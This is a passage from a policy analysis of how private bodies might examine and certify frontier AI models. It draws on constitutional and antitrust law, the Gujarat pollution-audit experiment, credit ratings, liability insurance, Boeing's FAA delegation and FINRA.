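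He goes into more detail in an essay for the Cato Institute. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, argues that the more a function coerces people, the more public control it needs. His reasoning and the court cases together suggest roughly this division:

| Power | Who could use it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish tests and voluntary guidance | Private body alone | Nobody has to comply |
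| Write binding rules | Private body proposes, agency approves and can change | *Sunshine Anthracite*; the amended horseracing law |
| Test models and audit developers | Private examiners | Their findings are advice until an official acts on them |
| Issue provisional certificates | Private body under published criteria, with an agency behind it | Limited and temporary effect |
| Compel a developer to hand over records | Agency, or private body with the agency's prior approval | Appeals courts disagree about approval afterwards |
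| Fine a developer | Agency, or private body if the fine waits for the agency's review | Same disagreement |
| Block a release | Agency | *Alpine*; a lost market may not come back |

Even testing, which looks like the safest power to delegate, involves a policy decision. Suppose 100 novices try a step in making a pathogen, and 12 succeed without the model's help and 20 with it. A private examiner can report the difference of eight, much as the FCC's non-profit reports an estimate. Deciding that eight is too many means judging how much danger the public should accept. If the private body sets the pass mark, an agency has to be able to change it. The FRONTIER Act partly provides for this, since a federal official would have to approve each examiner's benchmarks and methods.

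Blocking is the hardest power to delegate because a refusal can take effect without any government action. If a statute says that no frontier model may go on sale without a pass, an examiner's "fail" keeps the model off the market immediately. Any appeal to an agency would come afterwards, as it would have for Alpine. Congress could instead treat the fail as a recommendation and give an agency, say, 15 days to confirm it. Congress would then have to decide what happens if the agency misses the deadline. Letting the model go on sale could release a dangerous product, while continuing the ban would let the private body's decision stand without government approval.

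The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because only the secretary of commerce could suspend a model. Hassabis's compulsory stage would need a similar arrangement, but his promise of federal oversight is too general to show whether it would have one. Connecticut's pilot raises a different question, because the federal doctrine concerns federal power, and each state's constitution limits what that state can delegate.

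Supervision might not be enough if competitors sit on the board. The horse owners also argued that the Authority let self-interested people regulate their rivals, as in *Carter Coal*. The Fifth Circuit rejected the claim, in part because the statute bars people with financial interests in the horses from the board. Google's FARO would reserve places on its board for industry representatives. A small developer that failed FARO's tests could argue that its largest competitors helped write them. FARO could answer that the coal boards in *Sunshine Anthracite* consisted almost entirely of producers and their representatives, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because a public commission had the final decision.

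Such a board also faces an objection under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers, and the Senate to confirm the most senior ones. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its leaders are not appointed this way, and that a FINRA for AI would be too. The Fifth Circuit rejected the same argument about the horseracing Authority. It held that a body counts as governmental if the government creates it by a special law, for public purposes, and permanently appoints most of its directors. The Authority began as a Delaware corporation whose directors choose their successors, so it is private.

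The designers of an AI body therefore have to decide who appoints its board, and either option has a drawback. If the government appoints most of the board, the body may become governmental, and its directors would need proper appointments. If the industry or the board itself makes the appointments, the body stays private and needs close supervision. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, prefers a private board that the president cannot remove, because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The Washington Legal Foundation objects to that independence because, under its theory, anyone who executes federal law has to answer to the president.

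### Supervision against speed

Frazier points out that the constitutional remedy, government supervision, conflicts with the reason for delegating, because closer supervision adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. With looser supervision, however, the private body has public power without public accountability.

The 1934 Securities Exchange Act left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. In 1975, gaps in self-regulation led Congress to require federal approval or review of more rules and disciplinary actions, and to give the SEC more power to make and enforce rules itself. Frazier thinks some of this added oversight was justified because expulsion from the industry is a severe penalty for a private body to impose.

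The delay could matter a great deal in AI, where Hassabis wants the tests updated quarterly at first. In horseracing, the FTC has 60 days after publishing a proposed rule to approve or reject it. If an AI agency took as long, approval could take up two of the three months a set of tests was meant to last.

An agency can act faster than that. Under *Consumers' Research* it could approve new tests in an afternoon, so the dilemma is milder for tests than for punishments. But the public gains little when an official approves a decision without considering it. When the body wants to block a particular model, an official has to understand the evidence, which takes time and expertise, and the argument for delegating was that agencies lack both.

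Frazier would match the procedure to the stakes. Private bodies could update technical standards continuously and handle minor faults through provisional certificates and repair deadlines. Slower procedures would apply to blocking a release or imposing another costly penalty. Congress would set deadlines for the agency's review, choose a court for appeals, and decide in advance whether a developer could release the model with temporary safeguards while it appealed. Frazier would also split the work among several specialised bodies. Thomas would keep a single body but let the supervisor write a rule itself if the body missed a deadline, which would give the industry a reason to act quickly.

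These remedies depend on an agency with enough skilled staff to decide quickly. The CAISI staff who test models could form its core, as Thomas proposes, if the government gave CAISI the resources that some of SAFA's planners thought it lacked.

### Rivals who write rules together

The government has granted SAFA no power, so SAFA avoids the nondelegation doctrine but has little protection from antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* (Gavoor, 2026) describes antitrust as the central legal limit on industry self-regulation.

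Competitors may agree on technical standards, but they can face antitrust liability when a standard keeps a rival out. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal to approve it failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel makers had no immunity from an antitrust suit, although many state and local governments routinely adopted the association's code as law. Developers that publish their models openly could bring a similar complaint if SAFA wrote a standard that only closed models could meet.

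Good motives are a weak defence for restricting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the market they regulate is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A supervisor from outside that market has to review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them, and the mere possibility of review is not enough. Six of the North Carolina board's eight members were practising dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists,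 some of them in salons and shopping malls, to stop whitening teeth. Most of the dentists' complaints that prompted the letters were about these competitors' low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers.

This test is stricter than the one in *Consumers' Research*, where it did not matter how freely the agency gave its approval. The dental case applies to state boards, and the immunity of federal self-regulators depends on what Congress has enacted, but courts look for supervision in federal cases too. In 1963 the Supreme Court let two Texas securities dealers sue the New York Stock Exchange over a decision that the SEC had no power to review. In 1975 it protected the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust suits because the SEC supervised them. If its supervising agency approved everything without reading it, an AI body might therefore satisfy the nondelegation doctrine and still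 be open to antitrust suits.

Informal encouragement from the government gives companies little protection from antitrust law. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves, and the companies might cite this in their defence. But in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol argued that federal officials had known and approved, and the Supreme Court said that such tacit approval gave no immunity.

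Chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Rivals may say the same thing because they all believe it, so public statements are weak evidence of an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that point to an agreement, not just similar behaviour. The subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown had harmed them. But they could ask about meetings held as part of the joint work on SAFA.

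The Associated Press also reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Each is probably right about some kinds of work. If three developers agree on how to measure whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, the legal risk is small because each can still decide alone what to do about the result. If they agree that none of them will release a stronger model before June, they are agreeing to limit what they sell, and a court could well condemn that whatever their reasons. Hassabis's clause on "coordinating a slowdown" would involve the same kind of agreement.

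Even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses. If a delay cost ten million subscribers $2 each, the companies could owe $60 million. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for safety coordination. Until then, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would be exempt from antitrust liability. Under his plan, the new body would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval. Under the companies' September plan for SAFA, no official would approve its guidelines.

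### The European rule

European law also limits what a public authority may hand to a private body, but the limit depends more on how much discretion is transferred. The leading case is *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958). The High Authority was the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union. It had let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to even out the cost of scrap iron. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment and won.

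The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it could strictly review their use against objective criteria. It could not delegate a wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy, because that would transfer responsibility to bodies to which the treaty had not given it. The High Authority's representative could hold up the bodies' decisions until the High Authority approved them, but the Court did not think this was enough. An American court applying *Sunshine Anthracite* might well have accepted this degree of control.

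Even a severe power can be justified if the criteria for using it are tight. In 2014 the Court let the European Securities and Markets Authority, a public agency, keep its emergency power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) because the legislation set precise conditions for using it.

Under *Meroni*, a private testing body in Europe could probably run a test that the European Commission had specified and report the score, but could not decide what score was too dangerous. The EU's AI Act divides the work similarly for general-purpose models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but it keeps the power to fine the developer or restrict the model.

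## How an examiner paid by the examined company is corrupted

The courts require an official to keep the final decision, but the official still depends on what the examiner reports. If the report is false, the official may approve a dangerous model in good faith. Under the bills that would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), and under the White House Accord, the developer picks its own examiner and would usually pay it too, so the examiner can lose money by telling the truth.

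### When honesty pays

An examiner that finds a serious flaw in a developer's model can write a strict report or issue a certificate it knows to be false.

The examiner may lose the client if it writes the strict report. Let F be the yearly profit the examiner earns from this client, and r the discount rate, the yearly rate at which it marks down future income. A client that would otherwise stay indefinitely is worth F / r today. If q is the chance that a strict report drives the client away, the examiner loses q × F / r on average by reporting honestly.

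The false certificate costs it something only if somebody exposes it. Let p be the chance of exposure and L the loss that would follow, which could include the examiner's licence, its other clients and any damages. The examiner therefore gains from honesty only if

p × L ≥ q × F / r

If, hypothetically, F is $5 million and r is 10 per cent, the client is worth $50 million. If a strict report has an even chance of losing the client (q = 0.5), honesty costs $25 million on average. If the chance of exposure is only 5 per cent, L has to be at least $500 million to outweigh that, far more than a small firm has to lose. Raising the chance of exposure to 50 per cent cuts the necessary loss to $50 million. Assigning examiners at random makes q zero, because the developer has no say in who examines it next year. Almost any risk of exposure is then enough to make honesty more profitable.

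The number of clients matters more than the fee. Suppose exposure would destroy the examiner, and all its clients are worth the same. With ten clients it would lose $500 million, just enough to keep it honest in the example. With four it would lose $200 million, and the false certificate would be profitable. Doubling every fee would not help, because it would double both sides of the condition. The FRONTIER Act would require only the few largest developers to hire an IVO, so an IVO that did no other work would have few clients to lose. The bill would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits, which would lower L further.

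Delay also weakens the threat. If a flaw comes to light only through a disaster ten years later, an examiner with a 10 per cent discount rate would value a $500 million loss at about $193 million today.

The condition describes an examiner who only weighs gains and losses, and many examiners would refuse to sign a false certificate for any fee. But the developer chooses its examiner, so if nine out of ten would refuse, a developer that keeps looking will find the tenth. An examiner can also depend on the developer without charging fees. A non-profit whose research relies on early access to new models stands to lose that access, so F is whatever the access is worth to it. For an examiner on the company's own staff, like the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the US aviation regulator, F is a salary.

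### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits of their pollution. The original scheme had safeguards much like those in the plans for AI. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify firms that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the factories chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported.

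In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities, they randomly assigned 233 to new terms for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 as they were.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
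| Who paid | The plant, at a price it agreed with the auditor | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Rechecks | None that auditors knew of | A random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Engineers from independent colleges rechecked readings by returning to the plant, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the experiment, they also rechecked some plants that were under the usual arrangement, without warning the auditors, which let the researchers compare the two groups.

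The cheating was clearest in the readings for soot and other airborne particles. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself fell 73 per cent of the auditors' readings, but only 19 per cent of the engineers'. An auditor inventing a reading had good reason to choose one in that range, because it would pass without attracting attention.

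In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both the old and new terms, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where they had the new terms. The result therefore cannot be due to better auditors joining the new scheme. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. But in Gujarat, most of the false reports disappeared once the client no longer paid the auditors and someone checked their work.

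About six months after the last audits, the treated plants polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant). This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty comparison plants, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

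The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. When a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. Honest reports changed behaviour where a plant risked a serious penalty. The Accord's auditors could be honest and still achieve little, because the agreement has no penalties.

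The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but every treated plant's auditor became eligible at once, so something else might have caused the jump. The changes probably depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher pay without doing better work. Rechecks would do less if the auditor still had to please the plant to be rehired. With random assignment alone, q would be zero, but an auditor could still save money by not doing the work, which the condition above leaves out.

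Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in January 2015, according to 3ie, the non-profit that supported the study. 3ie attributes this partly to unusual circumstances, including a court order requiring the audits and a citizens' campaign against pollution. Even the plants and auditors agreed that the old system did not work, which AI developers have not yet done. India's national rules of August 2025 require random assignment of auditors to projects, but they also list audits that the company itself assigns among auditors' duties (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) explains that companies can use these audits to check their own compliance. If officials came to rely on those reports, the old conflict of interest would return.

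### What does not carry over to AI

A recheck can expose a liar only if two honest examiners would get nearly the same answer. In Gujarat, two honest examiners would have, because both used the same technology to measure the same chimney. Suppose one examiner reports that a model gives novices little help in making a pathogen, and a second asks cleverer questions and gets a great deal of help. The first may have lied, but it may also have been careless or used a reasonable method that missed the problem. No regulator could revoke a licence on that evidence alone, so p stays low.

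Better records would make a corrupt examiner somewhat easier to catch. If the developer had to keep a frozen copy of every certified model, and the examiner had to keep a full log of its tests, a second team could repeat those tests on the same model. This would expose invented results and selective reporting, but it would not catch an examiner that deliberately chose weak tests unless the state had approved the tests in advance.

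Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, with 42 firms auditing plants in the sample in 2009. A regulator might find only three or four firms able to examine a frontier model, some with past ties to the developer. A new examiner would need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where getting to know the client is expensive. A regulator could, for example, assign an AI examiner at random for four years with no possibility of renewal, which would allow time to learn the systems without giving the examiner a future contract to protect.

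The experiment also involved much less money. The plants were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million invested in each. If a month's delay to a new model would cost a developer $1 billion, it could afford to offer an examiner's staff a great deal, perhaps as well-paid jobs a year later. Random assignment does not prevent that, and neither do rechecks if the people doing them want the same jobs. Duflo and colleagues warn that over more than two years, rechecking staff might begin to collude with auditors. Barring examiners from working for an examined company for several years after they leave would help, but people with these skills have few other employers.

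Letting developers choose their examiners has one advantage. Examiners would have to compete, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark hope they would do so by inventing better tests. Random assignment could keep some of this competition if a licensing body sent more work to the examiners whose findings held up best, much as Gujarat's bonus rewarded accuracy. But that would require a good measure of accuracy, which nobody has for rare disasters.

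### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, had more reputation to lose than Gujarat's pollution auditors, but bond issuers paid them for the grades. Gabriel Weil, a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, writes in AI Frontiers that in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers shopped for agencies that would rate their securities favorably, and the agencies came under pressure to be lenient.

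Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues fit the condition closely. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, as we would expect with a larger F. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of CDOs, securities built from bundles of debt, and found that some of its staff were more accurate than its published ratings. The team that monitored existing ratings judged the CDOs more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

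In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings upfront. An agency presumably then lost less money by giving a disappointing grade, but issuers still chose who rated them. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar half-measure with yearly auditors. Their pay could not depend on the result, but an auditor who wrote a harsh report might not be hired again the next year.

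### Making the examiner pay for its mistakes

Weil, who is also a law professor at the University of Houston, would let developers keep choosing their examiner but would make the examiner an insurer. His July 2026 proposal would require developers to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would pay for harm that the developer caused. An insurer that judged a developer too leniently would charge too little and lose money on claims, even if nobody ever discovered its leniency. If it judged too harshly, the developer would go to a rival.

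The insurer could hire the same specialists an IVO would, make cover conditional on better security, and reassess the developer when it started a large training run or published a model's parameters. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, so it would not have to judge which models were safe. Weil thinks this is simpler than policing IVOs, because the government would be using IVOs for expertise it lacks, and it would need that same expertise to police them.

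Supporters of private examiners often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, but Weil thinks its history supports his view. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, because they paid when faulty wiring burned a building down. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but a faulty heater usually injures the person who bought it, so customers want the tests to be reliable. A hospital attacked by an AI model it never bought doesn't have a customer's influence over the developer.

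This assumes that victims can sue. In comments on a draft report for California, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that insurance probably won't work without liability. If a law protected certified developers from most claims, as Dean Ball proposes, an insurer would have little to lose by being lenient about the risks behind those claims.

The most serious objection comes from cyber insurance. In 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would push companies towards better computer security by offering discounts. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, describe how little came of this. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which could establish that a company encrypted its data but not how well. Most based prices on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Schwarcz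 and Wolff expect worse for AI, where past losses are few and safety is harder to assess. They add that insurers may avoid collecting details of an incident, because victims could obtain them and use them in court. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have the opposite incentive, since a written warning could save its licence.

Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price it is willing to commit to, not the exact probability of a disaster. Insurers covered satellites before there was any record of satellite losses, and pools of insurers covered nuclear reactors after a 1957 law. The nuclear example is weaker because, according to Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers had refused to cover the first power plants until the government intervened. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the idea, but he is frank about its limits.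 He finds that insurers have priced dangers they knew about fairly well, even with poor data, but have failed badly with dangers they hadn't thought of, such as terrorism on the scale of September 2001. He also argues that a crude price can still do some good, because if premiums rose with the number of users, a developer might release a model less widely, even if the premiums did nothing to make the model safer.

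### Disasters too large to insure

Insurers may not offer enough cover. After talking with insurers, Trout estimates that a few would insure a frontier developer for up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout. He expects nobody would sell cover much beyond $500 million. The FRONTIER Act counts property damage as a catastrophe only above $1 billion, so the available cover would probably fall well short of the damage from the disasters the bill is meant to prevent. Insurers are also pulling back from ordinary AI risks. Standard forms that exclude AI from business policies came into use in January 2026, and tailored cover is still the exception, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*.

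Trout would have the government require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. He would forbid developers from using captives, insurance companies that they own, because a developer with a captive would be paying itself to judge its own safety. He would press the industry to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the industry refused, the government would make existing insurers provide the cover jointly.

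In a mutual insurer, every developer would help pay for a rival's disaster and so would want the rival to be careful. Trout reports that most of the best examples of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. But the companies would own their examiner. Courts tend to judge whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could limit claims by keeping everyone's standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

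Even $2 billion is tiny compared with the losses in the worst cases. Weil cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that size, the expected loss to the public would be $16 billion a year. An insurer whose policy stopped at $2 billion would expect to lose only $2 million a year, so, much like an auditor paid to be lenient, it would have almost no reason to insist on expensive precautions against that disaster.

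Weil accepts this. He wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he wants public officials to monitor the risks that premiums do not reflect. Developers could share the cost of any one developer's catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do. Courts could also award punitive damages for near misses. If an AI agent did $1 million of damage in a way that could easily have cut off a region's electricity, the developer might owe far more than $1 million. He adds that the precautions that reduce smaller harms, such as tighter security and closer monitoring, are largely the same ones that reduce the largest harms. That is plausible for theft or escape, but a developer could prevent every ordinary claim and still miss a danger that had never led to a claim.

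Investors might supply some of the missing money. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors receive high yearly payments but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Reti and Weil estimate that developers would pay 10 to 14 per cent of the amount invested each year. If five developers paid $10 million each, the bonds would raise roughly $350 million to $500 million, which is no more than Trout thinks insurers might cover. Reti and Weil expect the bond market could grow to several billion dollars within years.

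Each developer's payments would rise or fall with an index of its safety practices, which Reti and Weil compare to a credit rating. They suggest that an industry consortium or a standards authority compile the index. If the developers funded the consortium and chose its staff, a generous score would save them money every year at the investors' expense.

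## What happened when other industries policed themselves

Aircraft makers, stockbrokers and nuclear power companies have each done part of their own policing for more than 45 years, under a federal agency's oversight. Boeing employees approve its aircraft on the government's behalf. Brokerages fund a separate body, FINRA, and nuclear operators set up an institute with almost no legal power.

### Boeing's delegates

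The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before anyone can sell it in the United States. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so the law lets it appoint people in industry to do some of the checking. Under the current scheme, fully in place since 2009, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of its own staff who act for the FAA. If Boeing changes a fuel valve, an engineer in its unit checks the new design against federal rules and signs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays that engineer, and the engineer's managers want the valve approved.

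The FAA meant to delegate routine work to manufacturers and keep anything new or safety-critical for itself, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It has delegated work in some form for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total.

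The FAA gave Boeing more of the work of certifying the 737 MAX as the project went on. In 2013 Boeing had 28 of the 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, it had 79 of 91. An international review team found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing had about 1,500 delegates, or about 33 for each person in the office.

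The documents that the FAA first kept and then handed over included safety assessments of MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down. A bad reading from a single sensor could trigger it. Boeing had designed MCAS for extreme manoeuvres and later extended it to lower speeds in normal flight. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, and that Boeing did not list MCAS. Boeing mentioned the extension in briefings but played it down. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA's engineers did not fully understand the software until after the first crash.

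The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that some of Boeing's delegates raised safety concerns inside the company but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of delegates said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, likewise concluded in February 2021 that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its independence. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Stricter compliance with that process would therefore not have caught the fault.

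The FAA's managers did little to check Boeing either. Diaz (2021) reported that some of their staff told the auditors that managers had seemed to agree with them in internal meetings, then decided in Boeing's favour after talking to the company. A month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing its engineers warned that the agency's Boeing office was mainly serving the company's certification needs. They thought it was against human nature to expect a profit-making company to always judge itself correctly with so much money at stake.

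In December 2020 Congress passed a law to strengthen the FAA's control, but the pressure on delegates continued. Between May and July 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's roughly 1,400 delegates, and 35 per cent of them raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Bloomberg. That is about 11 people, too few to show how common the problem was, and the FAA planned to survey the whole unit. One delegate had to explain to a manager why they had refused an approval, and said the company then looked for another delegate who would grant it, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern*. Another told the FAA that delegates were "supposed to be a rubber stamp", Stars and Stripes reported. Boeing managers could apparently shop for a lenient examiner within the company, as bond issuers did among rating agencies.

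### Which powers Boeing lost and got back

In November 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in February 2022 it did the same for the 787. This certificate, the last step before delivery, confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. The MAX crashes came from the design, which the FAA approves through a separate certificate, so taking back the final inspection could catch manufacturing defects but not design flaws. Congress addressed design in the 2020 law, which limits the FAA's ability to delegate approval of safety-critical features until it has verified the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

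FAA officials first tried to give Boeing back the power to issue the certificates in August 2023, citing a steady improvement in quality. The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) reported that the average number of faults inspectors found in each finished 737 had instead risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. The officials who made the request did not know about open investigations into pressure on delegates. The FAA had closed only 14 of 34 such cases, after an average of 335 days each. It said it had criteria for returning the power but could not produce them when asked. In January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 in mid-flight, and the FAA kept the power.

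Boeing employees in some workshops could still inspect the quality of their own work, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). The Air Current reported that an expert panel credited Boeing with a restructuring that reduced the opportunities for interference with delegates. But the panel still saw opportunities for retaliation, according to a letter from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee (2025).

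The FAA's next attempt was better designed. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks so that inspectors could compare the two sets of aircraft (FAA, 2025). After eight months the findings were comparable, and on 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the power to issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). The FAA had already renewed Boeing's whole delegation for three years in May 2025. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* notes that the previous renewal, in 2022, was also for three years instead of the usual five.

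Like the rechecks in Gujarat, the alternating weeks compared an examiner who had a conflict of interest with an independent one. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing them, so its managers had a strong reason not to interfere with the delegates until the trial ended. The result shows that Boeing's delegates can inspect honestly while they are watched closely. It is weaker evidence of how they will behave when deliveries are late and the FAA's inspectors have moved on to other work.

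### FINRA and the brokers

FINRA employs the examiners who inspect brokerages. The brokerages fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading, but they cannot choose a different examiner, so FINRA cannot lose a client by writing a strict report. This is the main advantage of a single compulsory body over competing examiners.

The industry as a whole can still influence its regulator. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), grew out of a 1938 law that extended self-regulation from the stock exchanges to dealers who traded outside them. By the 1990s NASD both regulated dealers and owned Nasdaq, the market where they traded. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Quoting only in even eighths kept the gap between their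 buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that dealers had too much influence over NASD, which had failed to enforce its rules against them. NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and moved its regulators into a separate subsidiary.

Two outsiders used a price database to expose what NASD had not. A developer's rivals and customers can't do the same for a model's hidden abilities, because nobody publishes data on those abilities comparable to prices updated every few seconds.

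FINRA's worst failures were frauds it did not find. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a brokerage that NASD and then FINRA examined for years, but neither discovered his Ponzi scheme before it collapsed in December 2008. FINRA said in its defence that he ran the fraud through an advisory business it had no authority to inspect. The SEC did have that authority and received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, but it missed the fraud too. FINRA had a weaker excuse for missing Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud, which used certificates of deposit from an offshore bank. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that it had received credible warnings years earlier and had not followed them up properly.

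A regulator can also catch misconduct and then do too little about it. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) covers American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, using FINRA's public register. Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA deserves some credit for publishing the register, which an industry club probably would not have done, but a great many known offenders kept their licences. Barring all of them would have been excessive, because some had only settled a customer's complaint, but FINRA could reasonably have barred the repeat offenders.

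### The SEC's growing part

After Congress strengthened the SEC in 1975, the private body that is now FINRA acted less and less on its own authority. Frazier's essay for the Cato Institute describes how the SEC combined its new legal powers with informal pressure. FINRA still does most of the daily work, but the SEC increasingly decides the rules and reviews the results. In Frazier's view, this kind of self-regulation slowly becomes federal administration, even though it is still called self-regulation.

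Supporters of a similar arrangement for AI can argue that this one has lasted nearly 90 years because Congress kept correcting it. Sceptics can reply that each correction followed a failure, so the design worked only to the extent that it stopped being self-regulation. The Nasdaq case favours the sceptics, since an outside agency with its own investigators had to repair NASD. But the SEC would have needed thousands more staff to supervise every broker directly, and direct supervision can fail just as badly, as it did with Madoff's advisory business.

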